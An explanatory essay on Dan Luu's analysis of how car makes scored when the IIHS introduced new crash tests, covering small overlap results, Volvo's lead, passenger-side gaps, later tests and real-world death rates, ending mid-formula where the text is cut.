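# Dan Luu's crash-test analysis: how cars did in tests they were not designed for

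## What Dan Luu asked and how he tested it

Crash-test ratings measure how a car model did when a testing body drove one into a barrier. A top rating may mean that the car protects people well in crashes generally, or only that its manufacturer built it for that test. In 2020 the engineer and blogger Dan Luu tried to find out which in *How do cars do in out-of-sample crash testing?* He could not afford to wreck cars under varied conditions, so he looked at how existing models scored when a testing body added a new kind of crash. Most makes did badly at first. Readers have since taken the result as a real-world example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

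### The old test and the new one

The ratings come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, which grades cars Good, Acceptable, Marginal or Poor. IIHS began rating cars in frontal crashes in 1995, with what it now calls the moderate overlap test. In this test, 40 percent of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier with a crushable aluminium face at 40 mph. By 2012 virtually every model earned a Good rating, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) gives those deaths as the reason for a new test.

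The small overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, keeps the speed at 40 mph but makes the barrier rigid and cuts the overlap to 25 percent. It imitates a crash in which a car's front corner hits another car, a tree or a pole. The main crush structures, the parts of the front end that fold up to absorb energy, sit in the middle half of the car, so a 25 percent overlap largely misses them, unlike a 40 percent overlap. The force then goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the firewall (the panel between engine and cabin), and it often pushes the wheel back into the footwell, where it injures legs and feet. The driver moves sideways as well as forward, and some belts and airbags protect poorly against that motion.

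IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2012) sets tolerances of only 0.6 mph in speed and one percentage point in overlap. Under IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2012), every car starts at Good and receives demerits for weak structure, for signs of injury in four regions of the dummy's body, and for poor control of the dummy's movement. A total of 3 or fewer keeps the rating at Good, 4 to 9 makes it Acceptable, 10 to 19 Marginal, and 20 or more Poor. A Poor mark for chest injury adds 20 demerits, enough by itself to make the overall rating Poor, and a Poor mark for structure adds 10.

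When IIHS launched the small overlap test, its president, Adrian Lund, said that most manufacturers designed their vehicles to ace the moderate overlap test and the government's full-width test but had not addressed small overlap crashes, according to Volvo Cars' *New crash test aims to drive improvements in frontal collisions*. Luu later set out to check this suspicion.

Manufacturers had a commercial reason to behave that way. After Volvo's S60 did well in the first round of results, IIHS surveyed Volvo's US dealers. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, reported that S60 sales at 158 dealerships rose 41 percent between the week before the announcement and the week after, from 267 cars to 376. But sales had been slack in the week before. Among the 156 dealers with figures for all four weeks, sales in the week after the announcement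 were about 16 percent higher than in the second week before it. About half the dealers reported more customers asking about the car, so the good result probably did raise sales, but by less than 41 percent.

### Goodhart's law, overfitting and Sun's compiler

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Luu uses neither wording and never mentions Goodhart, so the label "Goodhart's law" seems to have come from his readers.

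Luu uses the terms gaming, optimizing for benchmarks, and overfitting. In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the quirks of the data used to fit it so closely that it does worse on new data. The standard check is to test the model out of sample, on data that wasn't used to fit it, and AI developers use held-out tests for the same purpose. Luu applies the term to crash dummies. The usual adult dummy is modeled on an average American man of the 1970s, 5 feet 9 inches tall and 171 pounds, and Luu writes that most manufacturers chose anti-whiplash systems that help men but on average do little for women.

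Luu opens with a case from computing. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit consortium of vendors, universities and customers, publishes sets of programs for comparing processors. *SPEC CPU2000* (Henning, 2000) lists 14 programs in the floating-point set, SPECfp2000, including a small image-recognition program called 179.art. According to Luu, Sun Microsystems altered its compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it essentially rewrote the core of 179.art. The program's score rose 12-fold, and Sun's overall score rose by 20 percent.

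The two figures are consistent. The overall score is a geometric mean across 14 programs, so a 12-fold gain on one program multiplies it by the fourteenth root of 12, or about 1.19. The 12 looks too high, though. John McCalpin (2003), in *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark*, put the gain at 7.1. McCalpin worked for IBM, a competitor, but Sun's official results support his figure. The program's best time was 226 seconds in SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2001) for one 900 MHz Sun workstation and 31.8 seconds in SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2001) for its successor at the same clock speed, a factor of 7.1. That gain alone would raise the overall score by about 15 percent. Most of the actual rise, from 410 to 731, had other causes, since Sun had also changed the version of the chip, the memory and the rest of the compiler.

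A developer of the GCC compiler, pinskia (2007), describes the trick in *reorder class data members to minimize space waste* as turning an array of records into a record of arrays, so that all values of one field lie side by side in memory. Customers whose own programs did not suit that transformation gained nothing from it, but they could find out cheaply by running the benchmark under slightly different conditions and seeing whether the score collapsed. Each crash test uses up a car, so Luu had to wait for a testing body to vary the conditions.

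### How he chose and sorted the scores

Luu began with the dates when IIHS added its two small overlap tests, which he gave as 2012 for the driver's side and 2018 for the passenger's side. The second date is slightly late. IIHS issued its first passenger-side ratings in October 2017, in *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), and made them a condition of its top award for 2018.

He then kept only models released before the new test or close to its introduction, since engineers could have designed later models with the test in mind. Deciding which models were close enough took some judgment. Ford released one model in the year of the driver-side test and another the year after, and Luu could not tell whether Ford had made last-minute changes to them.

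For the remaining models, he separated scores for the original design from scores that followed a modification. This shows how a car did before anyone had prepared it for the test, and whether its manufacturer then fixed it. He used the overall rating, not the component marks. He grouped models by make, and kept Jeep and Dodge separate even though one corporation owned both, because buyers know the brands rather than the parent company.

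Luu based his ranking mainly on the driver-side test. Every car in a crash has a driver and many have no front passenger, so a manufacturer has the least excuse for skimping on the driver's side. The driver-side test had also been running long enough for modifications to show up, while many models still lacked a passenger-side score. He used the roof-strength test, which IIHS added in 2009, only for checking Volvo. A strong roof matters once a car has rolled over, and a manufacturer could object that its cars seldom roll over.

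Luu copied all of this by hand. IIHS offers its data through an API, but its terms restrict how users may display or discuss the data and forbid publishing aggregates, and Luu could not know what he would want to show until he had looked at the data. The work of copying limited how many makes he could cover. The post has detailed results for 14, though he gives the number as 12 in the conclusion. He left out Mitsubishi, Fiat and Alfa Romeo because of low or falling US sales, and Kia, Mazda and Audi because their tested vehicles overlapped heavily with others.

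He also left out Lexus because, he said, it had no relevant driver-side scores. That appears to be a mistake. The first 11 results, which Insurance Journal (2012) reported in August, included two 2012 Lexus models, both rated Poor. The same report lists the Mercedes C-Class as Poor, while Luu lists it as Marginal. Both corrections would strengthen his case. The Acura TL, from Honda's luxury brand, would weaken it. Luu did not cover that car, which earned a Good rating in the first round.

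### The reasoning as a small model

The inference from scores to motives is easier to check in symbols. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of serious harm that comes from crash type *i*, and *s*ᵢ the protection a design gives in that type. True safety is the weighted sum over all types:

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Ratings cover only some types. Suppose that each unit of protection in a rated type earns the firm *r* in extra sales, that protection costs ½*k*ᵢ*s*ᵢ², and that the firm puts a value *a* on true safety for its own sake. Maximizing the total benefit minus the cost gives

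*s*ᵢ = (*aw*ᵢ + *r*) / *k*ᵢ for a rated crash type, and

*s*ᵢ = *aw*ᵢ / *k*ᵢ for an unrated one.

A firm with *a* = 0 spends nothing on unrated crashes. Its cars have only the protection that the law requires or that work on other crashes provides, and that protection jumps when a new test is introduced. For a firm indifferent to ratings, *r* is zero and a new test doesn't change its cars' protection. The size of the jump therefore shows how much of the firm's effort was due to the rating.

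Cars also differ from Sun's compiler in this model, because protection in the rated crash is real protection. The fault lies in what the firm leaves out. If a firm has *a* = 0, *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, and small overlap crashes cause a fifth of all harm, true safety is 0.4 before the new test and 0.5 after it. The fifth is only an illustration. Luu gives an IIHS estimate that these crashes account for 25 percent of all vehicle fatalities, but Cicchino cites a narrower figure, nearly a quarter of the *frontal* crashes that seriously injured or killed people in the front seats, among cars with Good moderate overlap ratings.

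A low score before the test does not by itself show that a firm was chasing ratings, because *aw*ᵢ/*k*ᵢ is also small when protection is expensive or when the firm underestimates the danger. Expense is a weak explanation, because 13 manufacturers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles by mid-2016, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned Good ratings, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). In response to the idea that firms didn't know the danger, Luu says that people had linked small overlap crashes to a significant fraction of deaths since at least the 1990s. Volvo Cars dates its own similar tests to the late 1980s.

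The passenger side offers a better way to check whether manufacturers were simply unaware of the danger. A manufacturer that learned of it in 2012 and cared about it would have strengthened both sides of the car, though strengthening the left was enough to get the rating. Luu does not mention that, according to IIHS chief research officer David Zuby, the institute had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. A 2014 car that is stronger on the driver's side may reflect that advice, but this explanation becomes less plausible with each later model year.

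Luu's hypothesis would have failed if most makes' unmodified cars had scored Good in 2012, as Volvo's did. Good passenger-side scores from cars whose makers had faced only the driver-side test would also have counted against it, and he credits Mercedes, BMW and Tesla on that point.

IIHS adds tests where it has reason to think that cars are weak. It chose small overlap crashes because they were still killing people in well-rated cars, and it added the passenger side because its own research tests had shown a gap in protection. The poor first scores show that manufacturers neglected these crashes, but they are partly a result of how IIHS chooses its tests, so they don't show how cars would do in an unrated crash picked at random.

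### Limits of the data

IIHS usually publishes one test per model, so a result caused by luck can look like a property of the design. Two tests of the Dodge Dart gave different results. IIHS ran the second only because the cameras inside the first car lost power. In the first test, one door hinge tore away but the door stayed shut. In the second, the hinges tore off the frame and the door opened, so a driver could have been thrown out. IIHS's *Small overlap front* lists intrusion at the lower hinge pillar as 21 centimetres in one car and 35 in the other.

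IIHS averaged the two tests and marked the Dart's restraints down to Marginal, which carries 6 demerits, although under its protocol an open door means an automatic Poor in that category, which carries 10. Without the camera fault, nobody would have learned that the door could open. A one-grade difference between two cars can therefore be noise. IIHS acknowledged this for the 2015 Honda CR-V, which earned Good on the driver's side and would have earned Acceptable on the passenger side.

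Some cars get their rating from a crash test of a different model. The Kia Stinger's rating comes from a test of the Genesis G70. The G70 is 6 inches shorter, and the base version weighs about 500 pounds less than a fully equipped Stinger. In some cases, IIHS also accepts data from manufacturers' own tests, which it audits with occasional retests.

When a manufacturer modifies a car, IIHS usually publishes only the later result, so the most important missing data for Luu's question are the scores from before the changes. Two of the three Mercedes models in his driver-side sample scored Good after structural changes, and it is unknown how they would have scored without them. The missing scores probably make the manufacturers that modified their cars fastest look better than they should.

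Ratings can't be compared across weights either. Each car hits a fixed barrier with its own energy, which is roughly like hitting an identical car, so a 2,700-pound subcompact rated Good may protect its driver less well in traffic than a 5,000-pound SUV rated Acceptable. The ranking is therefore not a list of the safest cars to buy. This limitation matters less for the comparison Luu cared about, between the same make's cars before and after a test was introduced.

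## Results by manufacturer in the small overlap tests

Most cars did badly when IIHS first ran them into the small overlap barrier. Luu's appendix lists driver-side scores for 41 unmodified models from manufacturers other than Volvo. Of these, 2 scored Good, 8 Acceptable, 18 Marginal and 13 Poor.

The appendix also covers 31 models that manufacturers modified. After the last change that Luu records, 16 of them scored Good, 8 Acceptable, 6 Marginal and 1 Poor. Nine models have scores from both before and after a modification. Eight improved, seven to Good, and the one that did not improve was a Tesla.

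| Make | Driver side, unmodified | Driver side, after last modification | Passenger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | All Good | 1 Good | All Good |
| Mercedes | 1 Marginal | 2 Good | Generally Good |
| BMW | 2 Marginal | 1 Good | 5 Good |
| Honda | 2 Good, 1 Marginal, 2 Poor | 1 Good | 3 Good, 2 Acceptable |
| Toyota | 1 Acceptable, 4 Marginal, 1 Poor | 4 Good, 2 Acceptable, 1 Marginal, 1 Poor | Generally the same as the driver side before modification |
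| Ford | 1 Marginal, 1 Poor | 2 Acceptable, 1 Marginal | 1 Good, 2 Poor |
| Chevrolet | 1 Acceptable, 2 Marginal | 3 Good, 2 Acceptable | 1 Marginal |
| Subaru | None | 2 Good, 1 Acceptable | 1 Marginal |
| Tesla | 1 Acceptable | 1 Acceptable | No scores listed |
| Hyundai | 1 Acceptable, 3 Marginal, 1 Poor | None | 2 Good, 1 Acceptable |
| Dodge | 2 Acceptable, 1 Marginal, 2 Poor | 2 Marginal | None |
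| Nissan | 2 Acceptable, 5 Poor | 1 Good, 1 Marginal | 2 Good, 1 Acceptable, 1 Marginal |
| Jeep | 1 Marginal, 1 Poor | 1 Marginal | 1 Good, 1 Poor |
| Volkswagen | 2 Marginal | 2 Good | 3 Acceptable, 1 Marginal |

The table omits the two Fords, both rated Acceptable, that Luu could not classify as modified or unmodified. He lists six Honda models for the passenger-side test but gives scores for only five.

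Luu sorted the makes into five tiers. Volvo is alone in tier 1, for cars that were good without modification. No make is in tier 2, for mediocre cars that became good. Mercedes and BMW are in tier 3, for poor cars that became good. Honda, Toyota, Subaru, Chevrolet, Tesla and Ford are in tier 4, for poor cars that became mediocre. Hyundai, Dodge, Nissan, Jeep and Volkswagen are in tier 5, for cars that stayed poor or were not modified. "Poor" has its everyday meaning here and is not the test rating, since both BMWs were rated Marginal.

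Luu calls these descriptions approximate and names Honda, Ford and Tesla as the worst fits. Honda had two unmodified cars rated Good, Tesla had only one model, and Ford could be placed between tiers 4 and 5 or above both. Volkswagen also fits badly. Both of the models it modified were eventually rated Good, but each needed two rounds of changes, and the later one didn't reach Good until 2016.

### Volvo's own small overlap test

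Every Volvo that Luu examined scored Good in the driver-side and passenger-side small overlap tests and in the roof test. Volvo made one relevant change, in 2013, when it set the XC60's side curtain airbags to deploy in small overlap crashes.

Volvo had long run a similar test of its own. Jakobsson, McInally and colleagues (2013), in *Severe Frontal Collisions with Partial Overlap*, date the method to the early 1990s, a little later than IIHS does. It used a fixed rigid barrier, an overlap of 20 to 40 percent and speeds up to 65 km/h (40 mph), ranges that include the IIHS test's 25 percent and 40 mph. The 850 of 1991 was the first Volvo designed around the results. Its front members follow the line of the wheel housings, and in later refinements of the design the upper members pass force through the windshield pillars into the roof and doors.

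So the test was hardly out of sample for Volvo. Its Good scores are evidence that a manufacturer could find this problem in real crashes and solve it two decades before anyone rated it, but they are weaker evidence about crashes Volvo had not thought to test. Even the S60 had a flaw in its first test, where IIHS noted that the dummy's head slid into a gap between the front and side airbags.

### What the 2012 ratings add

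IIHS's first small overlap results, released in August 2012, provide a partial check on Luu's sample. Claims Journal lists 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. The Volvo S60 and Acura TL were rated Good and the Infiniti G Acceptable. The Acura TSX, BMW 3 series, Lincoln MKZ and Volkswagen CC were Marginal, and the Mercedes C-Class, Audi A4 and two Lexus models were Poor. Eight of the 11 were Marginal or Poor, close to the three in four in Luu's sample. The Volkswagen lost its driver's door, which had never happened before in an IIHS test. The Lexus IS had up to ten times as much intrusion into the cabin as the Volvo.

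Acura's two results differ by two grades, so the TL's Good rating is poor evidence of a company-wide policy. It does show that a car not made by Volvo could pass on the first attempt.

IIHS tested the C-Class twice, and Luu's appendix lists the Marginal rating from the second test. In the first test, the side curtain airbag of a 2012 car did not deploy. Mercedes reprogrammed the airbag for cars built after December 2012, and a 2013 car with the new programming earned the Marginal rating, according to IIHS's *2014 Mercedes-Benz C-Class*. Luu's "unmodified" score for the C-Class therefore includes the airbag change. With the original rating instead, his 41 scores include 17 Marginal and 14 Poor.

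The new programming did not improve protection for the driver's legs. The second car was rated Poor for both structure and lower-leg protection, and its footrest moved back 50 centimetres, compared with 32 in the first car, although Mercedes had not changed the structure. Mercedes did better in later passenger-side tests, where its cars generally scored Good, as did all five BMWs. Luu takes this as a sign that neither company had strengthened only the driver's side.

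In December 2012 IIHS rated 18 moderately priced midsize cars, and 13 earned Good or Acceptable. The Auto Channel's *IIHS-Family Cars Outperform Luxury Models In Rigorous New IIHS Crash Test* (2012) attributes this partly to preparation by manufacturers. IIHS tells them about new tests in advance, and five had changed their midsize cars. Honda engineered the new Accord for the test. Ford and Nissan altered the structure of cars already in production, while Subaru and Volkswagen changed airbag controls so the side curtain airbags would deploy. *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012) advises buyers to check the build date on the doorjamb, because the Ford Fusion's rating applied only to cars built after December.

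Eight of the 18 cars had such changes. Neither report mentions changes to the other ten, which scored 1 Good, 5 Acceptable, 2 Marginal and 2 Poor. Six of those ten were therefore at least Acceptable, compared with 10 of 41 in Luu's tally. Ten cars is a small sample, and some were nearly identical, but the gap suggests that the failure rate depended a good deal on the class of car.

The Suzuki Kizashi, on sale since the 2010 model year, was the only one of the ten cars rated Good. It was also the only midsize car in the round rated Good for structure. Suzuki had announced a month earlier that it would stop selling cars in the United States. Luu did not cover Suzuki, but his conclusion that only Volvo took these crashes seriously holds for the makes he examined.

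The two cars rated Poor were both Toyotas, the Camry and the Prius v. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Safety Group Releases Car Ratings Based on New Crash Test* (2012) noted that the Camry, after its redesign for 2012, had earned IIHS's Top Safety Pick award and five stars from the federal government. In the small overlap test the steering wheel moved so far to the right that the dummy's head barely touched the front airbag. Toyota promised to "respond to the challenge". By Luu's count, Toyota had four models with scores from before and after a modification, and three of them reached Good.

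Nissan had the most Poor scores, with five among its seven unmodified models. Luu found a later score for only one of those five models, which improved to Good after structural changes in 2015.

### Tesla's reply

Tesla's Model S scored Acceptable in 2017, after two tests. IIHS's *2017 Tesla Model S* reports that in the second car the seat belt still let the dummy's head and torso travel too far forward, so that the head began to slide off the airbag. The structure was Good in the first test and Acceptable in the second, and IIHS combined them as Acceptable, according to SlashGear's *As Tesla Protests, What Exactly Is IIHS' Small Overlap Front Test?*

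Tesla disputed the rating. *Tesla Pushes Back After Model S Misses Top Crash-Test Rating* (Farber, 2017) quotes a spokesperson as saying that IIHS and similar groups had "methods and motivations that suit their own subjective purposes". The spokesperson called the US government's testing the most objective and said it had found that the Model S and Model X had the lowest probability of injury of any cars tested, "making them the safest cars in history". But the government did not run a small overlap test, as Motor Authority pointed out, so its results could not refute a finding about small overlap crashes.

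Luu thinks Tesla's score was ordinary but its response was unusual. He argues that a company serious about safety would have promised to investigate and later published a detailed account of what went wrong. This criticism is about Tesla's public relations, and one model rated Acceptable is little evidence about its engineering.

### The passenger side

In 2016 IIHS published research tests of seven small SUVs, all with Good driver-side ratings. It ran the right side of each into the same barrier used in the driver-side test. The Hyundai Tucson would have earned a Good rating; the Buick Encore, Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 would have earned Acceptable; the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester would have earned Marginal; and the Toyota RAV4 would have earned Poor.

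The RAV4 and Rogue looked different on the two sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. Maximum intrusion was greater on the passenger side than on the driver side, by 13 inches in the RAV4 and 10 inches in the Rogue. The RAV4's door opened, and the Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical but also crumpled more on the passenger side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver side.

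IIHS thought the gaps for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough that they could be noise. Luu infers from Honda's passenger-side scores that the company had not made the same improvements on the passenger side as on the driver side. The scores support this only weakly, since three of the five he gives are Good and two are Acceptable.

His evidence is stronger for other makes:

- Toyota's changes generally left passenger-side scores where the driver-side scores had been before modification.
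- Chevrolet raised one model from Marginal to Good on the driver's side, and the same model then scored Marginal on the passenger's.
- Volkswagen's two modified models, both Good for drivers, scored Acceptable and Marginal for passengers. Two models that it introduced in 2015 were also Good on the left and only Acceptable on the right.
- Hyundai introduced a model in 2017 that was Good for drivers from the start but needed two rounds of changes to reach Good for passengers.

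Ford reinforced the driver's side of the Escape for the 2017 model year but not the passenger's side, and the car then earned a Poor passenger-side rating, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests*. Luu's scores do not include this result.

The first official passenger-side ratings, in October 2017, were much better, with ten of 13 midsize cars rated Good. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that the Volkswagen Jetta was Acceptable and the Chevrolet Malibu and Volkswagen Passat were Marginal. By then manufacturers had known for 16 months that IIHS was considering such a rating. Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who ran the research, said that some had clearly been "paying attention". The 2017 scores are therefore a poor measure of how cars did when nobody expected the test, and the 2016 research is a better one.

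### Other explanations for the poor scores

Manufacturers might have neglected small overlap crashes for any of four plausible reasons unrelated to ratings. The difference between left-side and right-side results is relevant to each.

Ignorance of the crash type could partly explain the 2012 results. IIHS said at the time, according to Automotive Fleet, that the only such tests in the United States or Europe were run at some manufacturers' own proving grounds. But IIHS had published a study of these crashes in 2009, and ignorance cannot explain the results of the 2015 RAV4 or the 2017 Escape, which their makers had strengthened only on the left.

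Manufacturers cannot redesign a car's front end at short notice, which may be why many of the structural changes in Luu's appendix date from 2015 or later. But the age of a design alone explains little about its results. Among the midsize cars of 2012, the recently designed Camry and Prius v did worst and the older Kizashi did best. Ford and Nissan also made structural changes within a model year. Long design cycles also don't explain why engineers who were already reworking the left side of a structure did not change the right side.

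According to The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers' Butts*, redesigning for the test sometimes took a lot of money and space, and some manufacturers worried about handling and fuel economy. Ford also argued in a statement to The Autopian that making an SUV as heavy as its Expedition do better in this test could increase injuries to people in lighter cars. These are real reasons to do less, but they apply about equally to both sides of a car, so they don't explain why a manufacturer would improve only one. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell, which explains part of the difference between the sides, but not an extra 13 inches of intrusion.

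**The greater exposure of drivers** is the best of the four defences because it would explain a difference between the sides. Passenger seats are often empty, and Luu adds that small overlap collisions are more likely on the driver's side. He therefore ranked makes on the driver-side test, where this defence doesn't apply.

An IIHS spot check limits how much exposure can explain. IIHS also ran the RAV4 and CR-V through a moderate overlap crash on the passenger side, and both would have earned Good. Passengers were no more exposed in that kind of crash, but countries that drive on the left test it on the right-hand side of the car, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to protect both sides. Mueller noted that they had no such reason for small overlap crashes, because only IIHS tested them. Although it covered only two cars, the spot check separates the effect of exposure from the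 effect of ratings better than anything in Luu's own data.

The timing also supports ratings as the explanation. There was no increase in passengers in 2017, yet manufacturers improved passenger airbags once IIHS had signalled a rating. In the model of a firm's choices, exposure affects the weight *w* on a crash type, which stayed the same, while the reward *r* for a good rating went up. Exposure and IIHS's advice to fix the driver's side first can justify the order in which manufacturers worked, but they are a weak excuse for a new 2017 design with the same gap.

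### Gaming and neglect

Luu uses "gaming" for Sun's compiler and "optimizing for benchmarks" for the cars. Sun's trick did little for customers' own programs, whereas a stronger left side or a curtain airbag that deploys in time helps real drivers. The carmakers were at fault for neglecting crashes that no test scored.

Luu's clearest example of this neglect is cars sold in Africa, where crash testing began only recently. Manufacturers sold cheaper versions there of what looked like the same models, such as the Nissan NP300 pickup. Luu says that they cut costs wherever they can without scoring poorly, and that with no African test they could cut much further.

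The RAV4 comes closest to gaming in the stronger sense. Its rating fell from Good to Poor when the barrier was moved to the passenger side, much as a benchmark cheat's score would collapse under a slight change of conditions. Its drivers were still better protected than before the test was introduced. Adding tests makes cars safer when a manufacturer neglects unscored crashes, because it will usually respond with real protection, but a manufacturer that games its scores may respond with only another trick.

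## What later crash tests and road deaths add

At the end of his 2020 post, Luu wrote that it was "plausible and perhaps even likely" that most makes other than Volvo would get mediocre or poor scores if a testing body added another kind of crash. IIHS has since introduced three relevant tests: a harder side test, a frontal test with a dummy in the back seat, and a whiplash test.

| Test, class and date of results | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor | Volvo |
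|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side, small SUVs, October 2021 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | XC40 Acceptable |
| Side, midsize SUVs, May 2022 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0 | None in batch |
| Side, midsize cars, August 2022 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | None in batch |
| Back seat, small SUVs, December 2022 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | XC40 Good |
| Back seat, midsize luxury SUVs, December 2023 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | XC60 Good |
| Whiplash, small SUVs, January 2026 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 3 | XC40 Acceptable |

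### The harder side test

The original side test, from 2003, hits the car with a 3,300-pound barrier on wheels at 31 mph. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) describes a replacement that uses a 4,200-pound barrier at 37 mph, which carries 82 percent more energy. The new barrier also bends around the post between the front and rear doors, as the front of a real SUV does, and dents the doors on either side. All 20 small SUVs in the first batch had Good ratings in the old test, but only the Mazda CX-5 earned one in the new test.

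Volvo did no better than its rivals. Of the ten models that scored Acceptable or better, only the XC40 had a Marginal mark for structure. Luu added the result to his post in 2021 and noted that Volvo was the only one of his three best makes with a score by then. Two larger Volvos later earned different ratings, Good in IIHS's *2023 Volvo XC90* and Acceptable in IIHS's *2024 Volvo XC60 Recharge*.

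Vehicle height mattered a good deal. More than half the midsize SUVs scored Good, and IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* (2022) suggests that taller vehicles may benefit because the barrier strikes them lower on the side. Among midsize cars, which are lower, only the Subaru Outback scored Good, according to IIHS's *Few midsize cars excel in updated side crash test* (2022). Toyota's Highlander SUV scored Good and its Camry scored Poor, and Nissan's Pathfinder and Altima differed in the same way. A company's attitude to safety doesn't easily explain such differences between its own vehicles.

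Across the three batches, 33 of 45 models rated below Good, so Luu was right if "mediocre" includes Acceptable. He was wrong if it means only Marginal or Poor, because just 20 of the 45 got those ratings, compared with three in four of his small overlap sample. The test is also an imperfect check of his idea, because a car can fail it even if its maker took side crashes seriously but planned for a weaker blow.

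### The back seat

The updated moderate overlap test is a cleaner trial, because IIHS kept the speed, barrier and overlap the same and added only a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child, behind the driver. All 15 small SUVs in the first batch had Good ratings in the original test, and nearly all still protected the driver well in every respect. But nine protected the rear passenger so badly that they were rated Poor overall, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022).

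Much of the difference between the front and back seats came from the seat belts. Front belts have tensioners, which tighten the belt as a crash begins, and force limiters, which then let out some webbing to reduce the force on the chest. Fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts in the back. In vehicles from model year 2007 onward, a belted person's risk of fatal injury was 46 percent higher in the back seat than in the front.

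Volvo kept its lead here. The XC40 was the only one of the 15 with a Good mark in every component. The other model rated Good, the Ford Escape, earned that rating only for vehicles built after Ford adjusted the rear belts in May 2022. A year later, the XC60 was the only vehicle in its batch with Good marks throughout, according to IIHS's *Three midsize luxury SUVs excel in back seat protection* (2023). In IIHS's *Three midsize luxury SUVs earn highest award with solid back seat protection* (2024), the XC90 was also rated Good, though with a slightly elevated risk of chest and head or neck injuries.

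The group of eight vehicles that included the XC60 also supports Luu's placing of Mercedes and BMW in the top three. The Mercedes GLE was rated Good, and the BMW X3 moved from Acceptable to Good when IIHS revised its criteria in 2024. The only other Good rating went to a Lincoln. Eight vehicles is a small sample, but Luu's ranking was based on a different crash test a few years earlier and still matched these results.

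Most other vehicles did poorly at first. IIHS's *News releases* for 2023 report Good ratings for four of 13 midsize SUVs, one of seven midsize cars, and none of the five small cars, five small pickups or four minivans. Including the two SUV batches in the table, ten of 57 vehicles were rated Good, and two of the ten were Volvos. Three of four large pickups were rated Poor.

Scores then rose quickly. Hyundai's Sonata rose from the lowest rating in 2023 to the highest for the 2025 model after Hyundai put tensioners and force limiters in the rear belts, according to Michigan Public's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026). By March 2025, about 60 percent of the 2025 models tested were Acceptable or Good (IIHS, 2025). IIHS had just made an Acceptable score a condition of its lower award, and the number of winners fell from 71 to 48. A year later, 63 vehicles qualified even though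 both awards now required a Good score (IIHS, 2026). But no minivan won an award in either year, and in mid-2025 the Honda CR-V was still Poor and the Toyota RAV4 Marginal, according to The Autopian.

Manufacturers had similarly neglected the passenger side in small overlap crashes. They already fitted the better belts in the front seats, so they almost certainly knew about the technology, and many added it to the back seat soon after IIHS began scoring that seat.

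### Whiplash, and how much the prediction risked

The whiplash test of January 2026 covers rear-end crashes, which Luu had said he would like to test. Four of the first 18 small SUVs tested scored Good, according to IIHS (2026). Luu had singled out Volvo and Toyota for seats that protect both men and women from whiplash. Toyota's RAV4 was one of the four, but Claims Journal (2026) lists the Volvo XC40 as only Acceptable and the BMW X1 as Marginal.

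Volvo therefore led in one of the three later tests and had no visible advantage in the other two. This is less surprising given that it had long run its own version of the small overlap test.

The other half of the prediction, that most makes would fall short, was fairly safe. When IIHS introduced its first frontal test in 1995, most vehicles were rated Poor or Marginal. About one in five models earned a Good rating in the first side test of 2003, and about one in ten in the small overlap test, according to IIHS. Jessica Jermakian, who runs IIHS's vehicle research, told NPR that when every vehicle does well on a test, there is an opportunity to raise the bar, so low scores on a new test are to be expected. The quick design improvements that followed are better evidence for Luu's view, because they show what manufacturers could have done earlier.

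### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

A manufacturer that builds for the test might raise its score without protecting anyone on the road. Teoh and Monfort checked this for the driver-side small overlap test in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (2023). They divided driver deaths by the number of drivers involved in police-reported frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of an outcome, to control for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

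Drivers of cars rated Good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated Poor. The reduction was 11 percent for Acceptable cars and 5 percent for Marginal ones. All but the Marginal result were statistically significant. Most of the benefit came with an Acceptable rating, and a Good rating added about one percentage point.

The 12 percent reduction probably understates how much the design changes helped in small overlap crashes, which they were meant for. Federal databases don't identify these crashes, so the estimate covers all frontal crashes. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of frontal deaths, and a better rating made no difference in the rest, a 12 percent reduction overall would mean a 48 percent reduction in small overlap deaths. But the estimate doesn't control for the age of the design. Cars rated good tend to be newer designs, and other improvements in them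 may account for part of the 12 percent.

### The estimate of 48,352 lives saved

IIHS has also estimated the effect of its whole programme. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, put the number of lives saved from 1999 to 2024 at 48,352. They first calculated the effectiveness *E* of a Good rating in each test, which is one minus the death rate in Good cars divided by the death rate in all other rated cars. If *D* people died in a given year, *g* is the share of rated cars on the road with a Good rating that year, and *g*₀ is the share in the baseline year, then

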